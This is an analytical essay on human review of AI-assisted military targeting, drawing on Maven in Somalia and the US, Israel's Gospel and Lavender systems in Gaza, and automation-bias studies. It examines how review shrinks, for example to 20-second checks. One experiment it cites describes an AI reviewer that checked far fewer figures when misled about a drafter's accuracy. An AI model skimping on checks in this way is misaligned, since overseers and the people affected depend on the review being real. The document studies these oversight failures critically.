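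The model also shows the effect of a reviewer trusting a system too much. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers rather than people checked AI-written briefs. When Lijo told a reviewer that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

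The closest evidence on how people respond to a more accurate system comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some had an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time and others had one that was right about 75 per cent, and all knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed the AI more automatically and judged the candidates less accurately. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

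Dell'Acqua explains it with a model in which people look closely only when the AI leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. If they count that effort as a tenth of the value of a correct decision, they look only when the AI's estimate of the chance that a candidate is good falls between 10 and 90 per cent. A more precise AI leaves fewer cases in that range. In the model, the combined accuracy of the person and the AI first falls as the AI improves, then recovers as the AI approaches perfection. The experiment does not show where a system with a 2 per cent error rate would be on that curve.

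Few studies measure a catch rate directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Doctors are trained to notice such errors, so the worked example's catch rate of half for careful review may be too high.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Bastani and Cachon suggesting that as an AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to keep checking its output becomes harder and more expensive. Organisations could pay or order people to do this, but if a supervisor judges reviewers by results, a reviewer who approves everything from a 98 per cent accurate system will look almost as good as one who reads every page.

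### Correct identification and a justified strike

The formula works only if "error" covers every reason not to attack. Makers and users of image-recognition software usually report something narrower, such as how often it tells a lorry from a tree. The software may correctly recognise a warehouse and three lorries while the target folder relies on a two-year-old report that the enemy stores rockets there. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has raised the same concern about old data. The image of the warehouse may also not show the people inside.

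Suppose that software nominates a certain model of truck as a target and recognises it correctly 98 per cent of the time, but civilians now drive 15 per cent of those trucks. About 17 per cent of its nominations are then wrong. If engineers cut the recognition errors from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the share of wrong nominations drops only to about 15 per cent. To find the remaining errors, somebody needs to know who is driving, and a sharper picture of the truck may not show that.

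A 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha illustrates the gap. Shabibi (2026) describes it in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian harm monitor Airwars that draws on Manson's book on Maven. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

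If Barakat's account is right, the software's output would still have counted as a success in a test of vehicle detection. It found a real vehicle near a raid, where a vehicle could have brought enemy reinforcements. But the commander had to judge who was in it, with little time to find out.

### What tests of Maven measured

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven are about 60 per cent for the system and 84 per cent for human analysts. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* says they measure how often each correctly identified objects in US military testing as of 2024. The figures come from a Bloomberg report by Manson, and the opening of that report appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

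Using 40 per cent as Maven's error rate in the formula would be a mistake, because the test concerned objects in images. A nomination normally combines several kinds of evidence, and people may have discarded many of the bad detections before anyone opened a folder. The 84 per cent also does not show how analysts would perform in the twelfth hour of a shift. Software has improved a great deal since 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the system the United States used against Iran in 2026.

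A system's accuracy also depends on where it is used. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's analysis, reports, citing Manson's book, that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead a commander who moves the system to another front.

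More recent public figures mostly concern capacity. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson as saying that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. If all 5,000 went to review, 1 per cent were wrong, and reviewers caught half of those errors, they would still approve 25 wrong targets a day.

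### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven reached an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. The table gives the figures that Bot Mutiny reports and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
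| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 79 deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that were harmful, from one in seven to one in five, could easily be chance, because it is based on roughly nine harmful strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one.

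The comparison cannot isolate Maven's effect, because the military does not disclose which strikes used it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The "after" period therefore includes some time when Maven was present but unused. The operators later found that it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong.

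American policy also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which The Intercept (2019) describes as lifting Obama-era limits. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors. Nicholas Rasmussen, who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center, told Defense One (2019) that the administration was striking a broader set of targets from the armed group al-Shabaab. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The new rules came nine months before Maven, so they cover part of the "before" period and make it a poor baseline for measuring the effect of either the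 rules or Maven.

The casualty data have weaknesses. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information, and that it is hard to establish who carried out a given strike. The page counts at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely American actions. The new analysis counts at least 104 in four years, so it apparently includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. The United States, by contrast, almost always stated after a strike that it had harmed no civilians.

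Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures do not show that Maven increased it either. They do show how a growing number of strikes can raise total deaths even if each strike kills fewer civilians on average. If deaths per strike had fallen by half, to about 0.2, the 153 strikes would still have killed about 30 civilians, more than the 25 killed in the earlier period.

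### If machines err less than tired people

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed the victims would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another member, who had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

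On this view, a short check of a good nomination should be compared with a short check of a bad one. Exhausted analysts may overlook a child at the edge of the frame, but software doesn't get tired. Even software that is often wrong can help, because it makes different mistakes from the analysts. Kraus reports that in one live raid, Maven's software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If the same detection can warn a crew about civilians, a faster strike could well harm fewer people per target than a slow one by staff without the software.

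This is a good argument for using the software, but a weaker one for cutting review. A force could use the same software to look for reasons not to strike, and keep the longer check. Also, the daily count of wrong approvals falls only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than the number of targets grows. In the worked example, the rate fell by a factor of 2.8 but the number of targets grew tenfold, so the daily count rose. It would have fallen if the number of targets had only doubled.

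The economist Moehring, quoted in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, suggests automating decisions when AI confidence is high and giving people the harder cases. That might work better than having people nominally check every case, if the system makes few mistakes when its confidence is high, including mistakes about who uses a building. Proving this takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, 352 consecutive drafts would have to pass a full audit without error to give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below 0.85 per cent.

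Better records could settle much of the argument. For every strike, a force would need to log the review time and whether software nominated the target. Investigators would then have to examine a random sample of strikes, including those nobody had complained about, and compare similar targets with and without AI. They would need about 500 strikes of each kind to reliably detect a difference as large as that between 5 per cent and 1.8 per cent. Comparing deaths would require more strikes, because a few can account for most of the deaths. For example, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon review of civilian harm that acknowledged this toll from two attacks in Yemen in 2025.

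Exercises could provide some answers sooner. A force could give the same target folders, some with known mistakes, to rested staff, hurried staff and the software alone, and count how many each got wrong. Records of real operations may not even show whether a strike used AI. When Airwars asked US Central Command about one fatal strike, a spokesperson said the command had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among 85 that had reportedly used AI.

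## Gaza: reported production pressure and checks lasting seconds

Israeli officers who took part in the campaign in Gaza have given the fullest public accounts of how reviewers handled AI-assisted target nominations in a war. The Gaza war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led groups attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took around 240 hostages. Most of the officers spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. They described checks that lasted seconds and superiors who pressed for more targets. The Israeli military replies that trained people select and approve every target under binding rules, and that the officers saw only part of the process.

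### A shortage of targets

In earlier campaigns in Gaza, Israel's air force used up targets faster than intelligence staff could find new ones. *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, cites intelligence sources who said the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in those wars. At that rate, it ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The table shows the investigation's totals and the daily averages calculated from them.

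| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

In 2019 the military created the Targets Administration Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the division was meant to build a target bank before a war so that the air force would have enough to attack when fighting started.

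Two years later, an officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." published *The Human-Machine Team*, which proposed a machine to generate thousands of targets during a war. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, identified the author as the man who by then commanded Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "human bottleneck" both in locating new targets and in deciding whether to approve them. Software that searches intelligence data can speed up locating targets, but faster approval needs more reviewers, better-prepared folders or shorter checks. The book shows how one influential officer thought about approval, but it was not an order.

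Aviv Kochavi, the military's former chief of staff, gave the best-known production figures in a 2023 interview. He said the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that once the division's machine was running in the 2021 war, it generated 100 new ones every day. The software doesn't account for the whole difference, because Kochavi was comparing some of the least productive years with an eleven-day war, when more people were collecting intelligence and Hamas was moving and firing. Even so, a senior official in charge of the target bank told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the military could now, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

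Ben Daniel (2026), in the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war in October 2023, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers that pilots had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu reportedly said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

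If the account is accurate, the approval process was still limiting the bombing at that point, and the head of government saw that limit as an obstacle. Strikes were also at their fastest then, at about 750 targets a day, compared with an average of 537 over the first five days and about 410 over the following 30. In 2023 the military kept up a rate that would have emptied its earlier target banks within days. AI probably helped sustain that rate, but so did the ground invasion in late October, because troops in contact with the enemy find their own targets.

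### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends places to attack, such as rocket stores and command posts. It uses data that the Targets Administration Division collects, which RUSI lists as drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources and records of how people and groups move. Officers told +972 Magazine that it also recommends private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. Senior Hamas officials usually go into tunnels when a war starts, so a system that finds junior members' homes can supply far more targets than a list of leaders could.

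The military announced on 2 November 2023 that it was using the Gospel to produce targets "at a fast pace". A senior intelligence official quoted in the announcement said the system allowed precise strikes that did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants.

Lavender marks people. As Fortune (2024) summarises the reporting, engineers trained it on data about known militants, and it scores people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The 2021 book gives examples of features such a machine could use, including membership of a chat group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. Many people in a war change their phone or address for other reasons. Officers told Abraham that another system, "Where's Daddy?", then tracked marked people and alerted staff when those people entered their family homes, where the air force often bombed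 them at night.

These systems and the staff around them account for most of the numbers in public debate, which count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | Kochavi | New targets created in some earlier years |
| 100 a day | Kochavi | New targets generated during the 2021 war |
| More than 12,000 by early November 2023 | Israeli military | Targets in Gaza that the division had identified |
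| 15,000 by 10 November 2023 | Israeli military | Targets attacked in Gaza |
| Up to 37,000 | Officers who spoke to Abraham | People whom Lavender marked as suspected militants |

The Guardian reported the figure of 12,000 in December 2023. That is fewer than the 15,000 attacks, so some of the attacked targets must have come from elsewhere or been added later, unless the two figures follow different counting rules. The 37,000 was a peak, and the number changed whenever staff changed the threshold. The peak was higher than Israel's estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members, which may partly be because Lavender also searched for members of Islamic Jihad.

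None of the five figures measures how many nominations reviewers processed in a given time. Without knowing how many nominations reviewers received and approved, nobody outside the military can calculate how many they rejected.

Sylvia (2025) notes that the military has not let outsiders examine the systems, so they cannot say exactly what the systems do. He concludes from the available reports that the military used AI to expand and speed up its targeting cycle rather than refine it.

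### Pressure to produce

An officer who had worked in the Targets Administration Division told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically, following a checklist. The officer said staff worked fast, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and felt they were judged on how many targets they generated. That fits the definition of a target quota, although the officer mentioned no number. The remark may describe work before October 2023, because the officer gave no date and the investigation drew on former as well as serving personnel.

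The phrase "mass assassination factory" came from another former intelligence officer, who said the emphasis was on quantity. According to the officer, a person would look over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

Officers who worked with Lavender in the first weeks of the war described more direct pressure. One told Abraham that superiors kept shouting "Bring us more targets" and that staff got through the existing ones very quickly. On days without enough people above the usual score, they attacked people with lower scores. When staff widened the definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence workers, some of whom move and communicate much as militants do.

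In the earlier example of army trucks, each time the threshold dropped, a larger share of the newly flagged objects were mistakes. The same would have happened here if people with higher scores were more likely to be correctly identified. Reviewers therefore needed to check names for longer than usual on days when few high-scoring people were left, which was also when their superiors were most impatient for names.

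The clearest testimony about skipping a check to save time concerns how targets were located. A source told +972 Magazine that the air force sometimes bombed based on a wide estimate of where a person's phone was, and killed civilians as a result. The source said the air force often did this to save time, even though a little more work would have given a more accurate position.

### Twenty seconds to check one fact

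According to Abraham, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right in 90 per cent of cases. About two weeks into the war, the military then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had marked someone.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, for dozens of people a day, and checking that each was male. The officer checked this because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes the officer as having "zero added value as a human" and feeling like a mere stamp of approval.

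Twenty seconds may be enough to establish whether someone is a man, but that check can catch only mistakes involving women. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them by mistake, and two of those ten are women (the two is an invented figure). The officer removes the two women and approves the other 98 people, including eight mistakes. Those eight would still get through if the officer spent 20 minutes on the same check. The officer would approve a policeman, a man with a militant's old phone or a man with a militant's name.

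The 10 per cent error rate came from a hand-checked sample that tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas. Hamas governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so someone could count as a correct result without being a fighter. A sample of 300 would put the true rate within about three and a half percentage points of the measured one, so its size was not a serious problem. But the result applied only to the list as it stood when staff drew the sample. Once they lowered the threshold, they were using a list that nobody had tested. If the rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been on the list by mistake. The share was probably higher at lower thresholds.

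RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Human Rights Watch (2024) looked at four digital tools the military was using in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Deaths authorised in advance

Officers told both investigations that commanders had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths before anyone looked at a particular house. One source told +972 Magazine about a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", which allowed staff to strike every target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths in its folder. Another, who had worked on earlier campaigns, said that in those campaigns a house with that estimate was approved only if a senior commander was known to live there, and not always then.

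Abraham reports higher numbers for the first weeks of the war. Officers said the military permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths shortens review because the reviewer only has to compare the estimated deaths with the limit. Checking an estimate against a limit of 15 takes a moment, whereas deciding whether one man's death is worth the deaths of his neighbours requires knowing who he is and what he does. In 1999 NATO also saved time by approving whole classes of targets in advance, but its political leaders kept the power to approve strikes likely to kill many civilians.

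### The military's reply

The Israeli military responded to the Lavender investigation in April 2024, saying that some of the claims were baseless and that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether a person is one, according to the statement reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It described its information systems as tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence from many sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions.

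In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) presents the Gospel and Lavender as part of an effort to make intelligence analysis more precise and effective. It says militaries around the world process large amounts of data in similar ways. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve any target an analyst identifies, as one part of a longer process.

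The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered their documentary *NAZA* at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They based the film on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In its first response, the IDF said that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes, and that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the military or in what role.

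On 1 October the military published a point-by-point rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, sets out. It says that:

- AI has never independently selected targets. Authorised intelligence officers identify them, professionals plan the strikes and operational commanders decide.
- Lavender is a database that assists analysts and not a list of targets approved for attack.
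- Binding directives have never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander, as one interviewee claims.
- The military never planned or approved a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that.
- Its directives distinguish fighters from civilians, prohibit intentional attacks on civilians and do not treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard those who stay.
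- It assesses the results of its strikes, and these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the military also complained that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures that would let anyone check the alleged strikes. It pointed out that international law requires an army to estimate civilian harm, so making such estimates does not show indifference. The filmmakers had not given the military a copy of the film, so it based its response partly on a representative's notes from a screening.

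The military's statements describe who decides and what the rules require, but they don't give review times. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reports that the military has also not yet said how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools.

The Israeli military's descriptions of the software are hard to reconcile with some of its earlier ones. Kochavi said the division's machine translated data "into targets for attack", and the 2023 announcement credited the Gospel with producing targets. The descriptions may be using the word "target" differently. If a nomination becomes a target only when an authorised officer accepts it, the software has only ever produced nominations, however little the officer did to review them.

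### Whether both accounts can be true

In 2024, two Israeli legal scholars, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, offered the most specific defence of the process. In their account, the systems are used at an early, intelligence stage. An analyst reviews what the software proposes, then other staff, including legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers, review the target again and sometimes reject it. A military official made a similar point about *NAZA*, telling i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first.

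Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares this account with the newspapers' and finds them "at least partially consonant". The officer who reported the 20-second check, the military's best-known critic on this point, was describing what happened "at this stage" and said permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. An analyst could therefore have spent 20 seconds checking a man whom someone else reviewed for longer.

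The later review could make up for the earlier one only if someone in it checked the man's identity again. A collateral damage estimate assumes the identification is correct. To question a folder's statement that the man is a militant, a lawyer would need a reason to doubt it and access to the intelligence behind the score. A former senior military official cited by the NZ Herald said that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, which made the finding hard to evaluate. The official was describing intelligence reports in general, which may not have included target folders. If the folders also omitted this information, the later reviewers could not have known which identifications had received only a 20-second check.

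Reviewers may also have been relying on software in their own work. According to the NZ Herald, the military uses data-mining software to estimate how many civilians a raid might harm. An internal audit found that some of the military's tools for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang.

The testimony also has weaknesses. The 2023 investigation rests on seven current and former intelligence personnel and the Lavender article on six officers, and readers cannot tell which units each of them saw. The 20-second figure comes from one officer. The 24 people in the film overlap with these earlier sources, since Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of the interviews in previous reports. The film therefore adds less confirmation than 24 new sources would. One journalist, Abraham, conducted or led much of this work. Officers who agree to speak may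 also be unusually troubled by what they did, although Abraham and Szor say that some were proud of it.

The Guardian, which produced the film, rejects the claim that the interviewees knew only the first stage. It says that some took part in the final approval of strikes, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. The military has said, somewhat inconsistently, that nobody can verify whether the interviewees served and that all of them served in the first stage. It may have inferred their role from what they said on screen, but then it cannot rule out that the film omitted what they knew of later stages.

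Timing could explain some of the disagreement. The officers describe the first weeks of the war in the most detail, while the military's statements from 2024 and 2026 refer to binding directives that staff under pressure may not have followed closely in October 2023. The fixed casualty numbers could be an example. A directive might let a mid-level officer approve strikes below a certain casualty estimate but still require judgement in each case. An officer whose superiors are demanding targets may read it as permission for every strike under the limit, as the source who described "Collateral Damage 5" did.

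The evidence suggests that, in the first weeks, some officers gave Lavender's nominations only a token identity check, and that other kinds of checks followed. It is unknown how many people were killed without a more thorough check. The military could narrow the dispute considerably by publishing how many nominations each of its seven stages rejected, and why.

### How much of it was haste

The officer's figures suggest that lack of time was not the main reason for the 20-second check. At 20 seconds each, checking 30 people takes ten minutes and checking 90 takes half an hour. With six effective hours a day and no other work, the officer could have spent four minutes on each of 90 people. There may have been other work, such as tracking people or preparing strikes, and the officer said the method "saved a lot of time". But reviewers with that much spare time differ from the staff in the earlier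 queueing example, who shortened their checks because the queue would otherwise never clear.

Seriously investigating each person would take much longer. The table shows how long 100 reviewers, each with six effective hours a day, would need to check all 37,000 people once. The number of reviewers and the lengths of the longer checks are hypothetical.

| Time per person | Total hours of review | Days for 100 reviewers |
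|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About a third of a day |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 62 |
| 6 hours | 222,000 | 370 |

A division with hundreds of staff could perhaps have spent 20 minutes reviewing each person and finished within three weeks, if it had trained enough of its staff for the work. At six hours per person, the reviews would have taken a year. Commanders who wanted to attack thousands of junior militants in the first month therefore had no time for six-hour reviews, but their schedule did not force them to cut reviews to 20 seconds.

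Targeting junior militants was a policy choice. An Israeli security official told +972 Magazine that the military had not regularly marked their homes for bombing in the past. Targeting them multiplied the number of nominations, and letting officers adopt Lavender's lists then removed most of the questions from each check. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the damage came from the systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

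Anger probably made those rules easier to adopt. Two days after the Hamas attack, the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". A source told +972 Magazine that a senior intelligence officer had set the goal of killing as many Hamas operatives as possible. Another source suspected that senior officers wanted an image of victory to make up for their failure on 7 October. People in that state of mind might have shortened the checks even with few targets and plenty of time.

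Trust in the machine mattered too, and anger may have strengthened it. One officer told Abraham that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable argument for using software, and supporters of Maven make a similar one about tired analysts. But the officer also said that everyone there had lost people, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. The sample in which Lavender was 90 per cent accurate gave this trust an official basis. After that, an officer who treated Lavender's output like a human decision was following the kind of standing instruction that Kahn and colleagues warn about, so automation bias only partly describes what happened.

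The filmmakers Abraham and Szor argue that the killing of civilians was deliberate. They quote an officer who said he understood that "the objective is to destroy". The military rejects this and says its aim was to fight Hamas and protect Israeli civilians. If Abraham and Szor are right, more review time would have saved few people, because reviewers would have spent it applying rules that already accepted the deaths. Ben Daniel also blames intent but gives speed a larger role. He argues that the government wanted more destruction than the old targeting procedures could supply, and that AI made this possible by turning mass bombing into thousands of separately approved strikes. The figures only partly support his argument. The bombing was fastest in the first two days, before the military had given officers general permission to use Lavender's lists, so the military did not need software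 to start it. It may have needed software to keep the bombing going for months with a folder and a signature for each target.

Demand for targets therefore seems to have shortened the checks mostly by loosening the rules, although there is also direct testimony of staff skipping a step because it took too long, as with the phone locations. In the Lavender case, commanders ran short of targets and superiors shouted for more. The military responded by lowering the score that put a person on the list and reducing how much an officer had to verify. An officer could then complete the required check of each name in 20 seconds.

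## The United States: from Maven exercises to the 2026 Iran war

Israeli officers have given first-hand accounts of reviewing targets in Gaza. Much of the public information about American practice instead comes from officials and contractors describing how fast their software is, so there is better evidence on speed and capacity than on what reviewers do.

The Maven Smart System is software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses the system.

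### From a yellow box to a strike order

CSIS describes the workflow from public demonstrations and Palantir's documents. Image-recognition models scan live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Analysts are responsible for checking the label. The marked objects appear on a map with other intelligence about the place, such as radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

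Once a user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it, compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and ranks them. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on a video feed, without leaving the program.

Language models were added to the system in late 2024. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can now ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The first model used for this was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon later ordered its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use.

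Much of the time saved had been spent moving data between separate systems. Working out which aircraft has enough fuel is arithmetic, which software probably does better than a tired officer.

So the system shortens target development, the choice of weapon, the tasking of a unit and the damage assessment. Its effect on target validation is less clear. In CSIS's account of the demonstrations, the user goes straight from selecting a detection to comparing aircraft, with no legal check, no-strike check or collateral damage estimate in between. The demonstrations may have left those steps out, and CSIS notes that the system also shows commanders where civilians are. In a real operation, staff may finish the reviews before the target appears on the strike officer's screen. But when a user can select a detection and order a strike in the same program, no slow handover between offices forces a pause,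 and the checks depend on the force's rules and on people following them.

Some of those handovers were deliberate. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor, Maven's founding director, put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence staff and delivering AI directly to the operations staff. Cukor was an intelligence officer who wanted troops to have better information. The separation between the two staffs caused delay, but it also meant that the people who identified a building were not the people who wanted to strike it.

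### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the early work with Maven. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps' commander, General Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the army's first "AI-enabled Corps". Kurilla later took over Central Command and brought parts of Maven with him, so the staff work in the Iran war developed directly from the corps' exercises.

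The corps practised in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account from within the corps, describes how staff used detection software to find training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. They sent the targets to an artillery brigade, which fired live rounds in Nevada, and a B-52 dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

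In the best-known result, from the 2023–24 exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and CSIS's source says it is widely considered the most efficient in US military history. CSIS presents the comparison as a measure of productivity and does not include how many wrong targets either cell chose. The exercises could hardly have measured the mistakes that matter most, because they took place on American bases, where the corps knew the location of the training equipment and no civilians could have moved in nearby.

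If both cells handled the same number of targets, the newer one had a hundredth of the staff for each. The effect on review may have been smaller than that suggests, because many of the 2,000 were presumably fetching and copying data. Cukor estimated that analysts spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis, which for 2,000 people equals the full-time work of 60. Even if software gathered all the data and the 20 did nothing but analyse, they would have had a third of the old analysis time per target. This estimate is very rough, and Cukor was not describing this particular cell, so the true ratio could easily be higher or lower. On these figures, though, removing clerical work would not be enough to cut the staff from 2,000 to 20 and keep the same scrutiny.

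The corps also had a goal for speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how the corps used Maven. Army Times quotes the study's description of the ultimate goal, which was to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". At that rate, a commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. If 20 people split the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

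Tactical decisions can include more than decisions to strike. The study lists collecting data, processing it, seeking permission, matching munitions and granting permission among the steps done by hand in the older process. If each target needs separate decisions about what it is, which weapon to use and whether to attack, 1,000 decisions would cover about 330 targets. Deciding to leave a target alone would presumably count as well. According to the Field Artillery Association's account, a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023 was meant to make sure the corps' data was ready, which sounds more like a test of the computer network than of anyone's judgement. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is therefore poor evidence that American officers have ever approved 1,000 strikes in an hour, or that anyone has asked them to.

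According to the same account, human review took much longer, with the corps completing its approval process for sensitive targets within two hours. That may include waiting as well as working time, but it suggests that in 2023 the corps still thought some targets needed a slower procedure.

### What the American daily figures count

Manson puts Maven at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards. An official described tenfold and fivefold gains to her, which match those figures if the starting point was about 100 targets a day.

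The army also gave the figure of 5,000 to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It said it had identified 55 targets a day with AI on a recent deployment, and thought more advanced tools could raise this to 5,000. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* cites a report by the news site 404 Media for this account.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
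|---|---|---|
| 55 a day | US Army | Targets identified with AI on one deployment |
| 1,000 a day | Manson | Targets Maven could process before language models |
| 5,000 a day | Manson | Targets Maven could process with language models |
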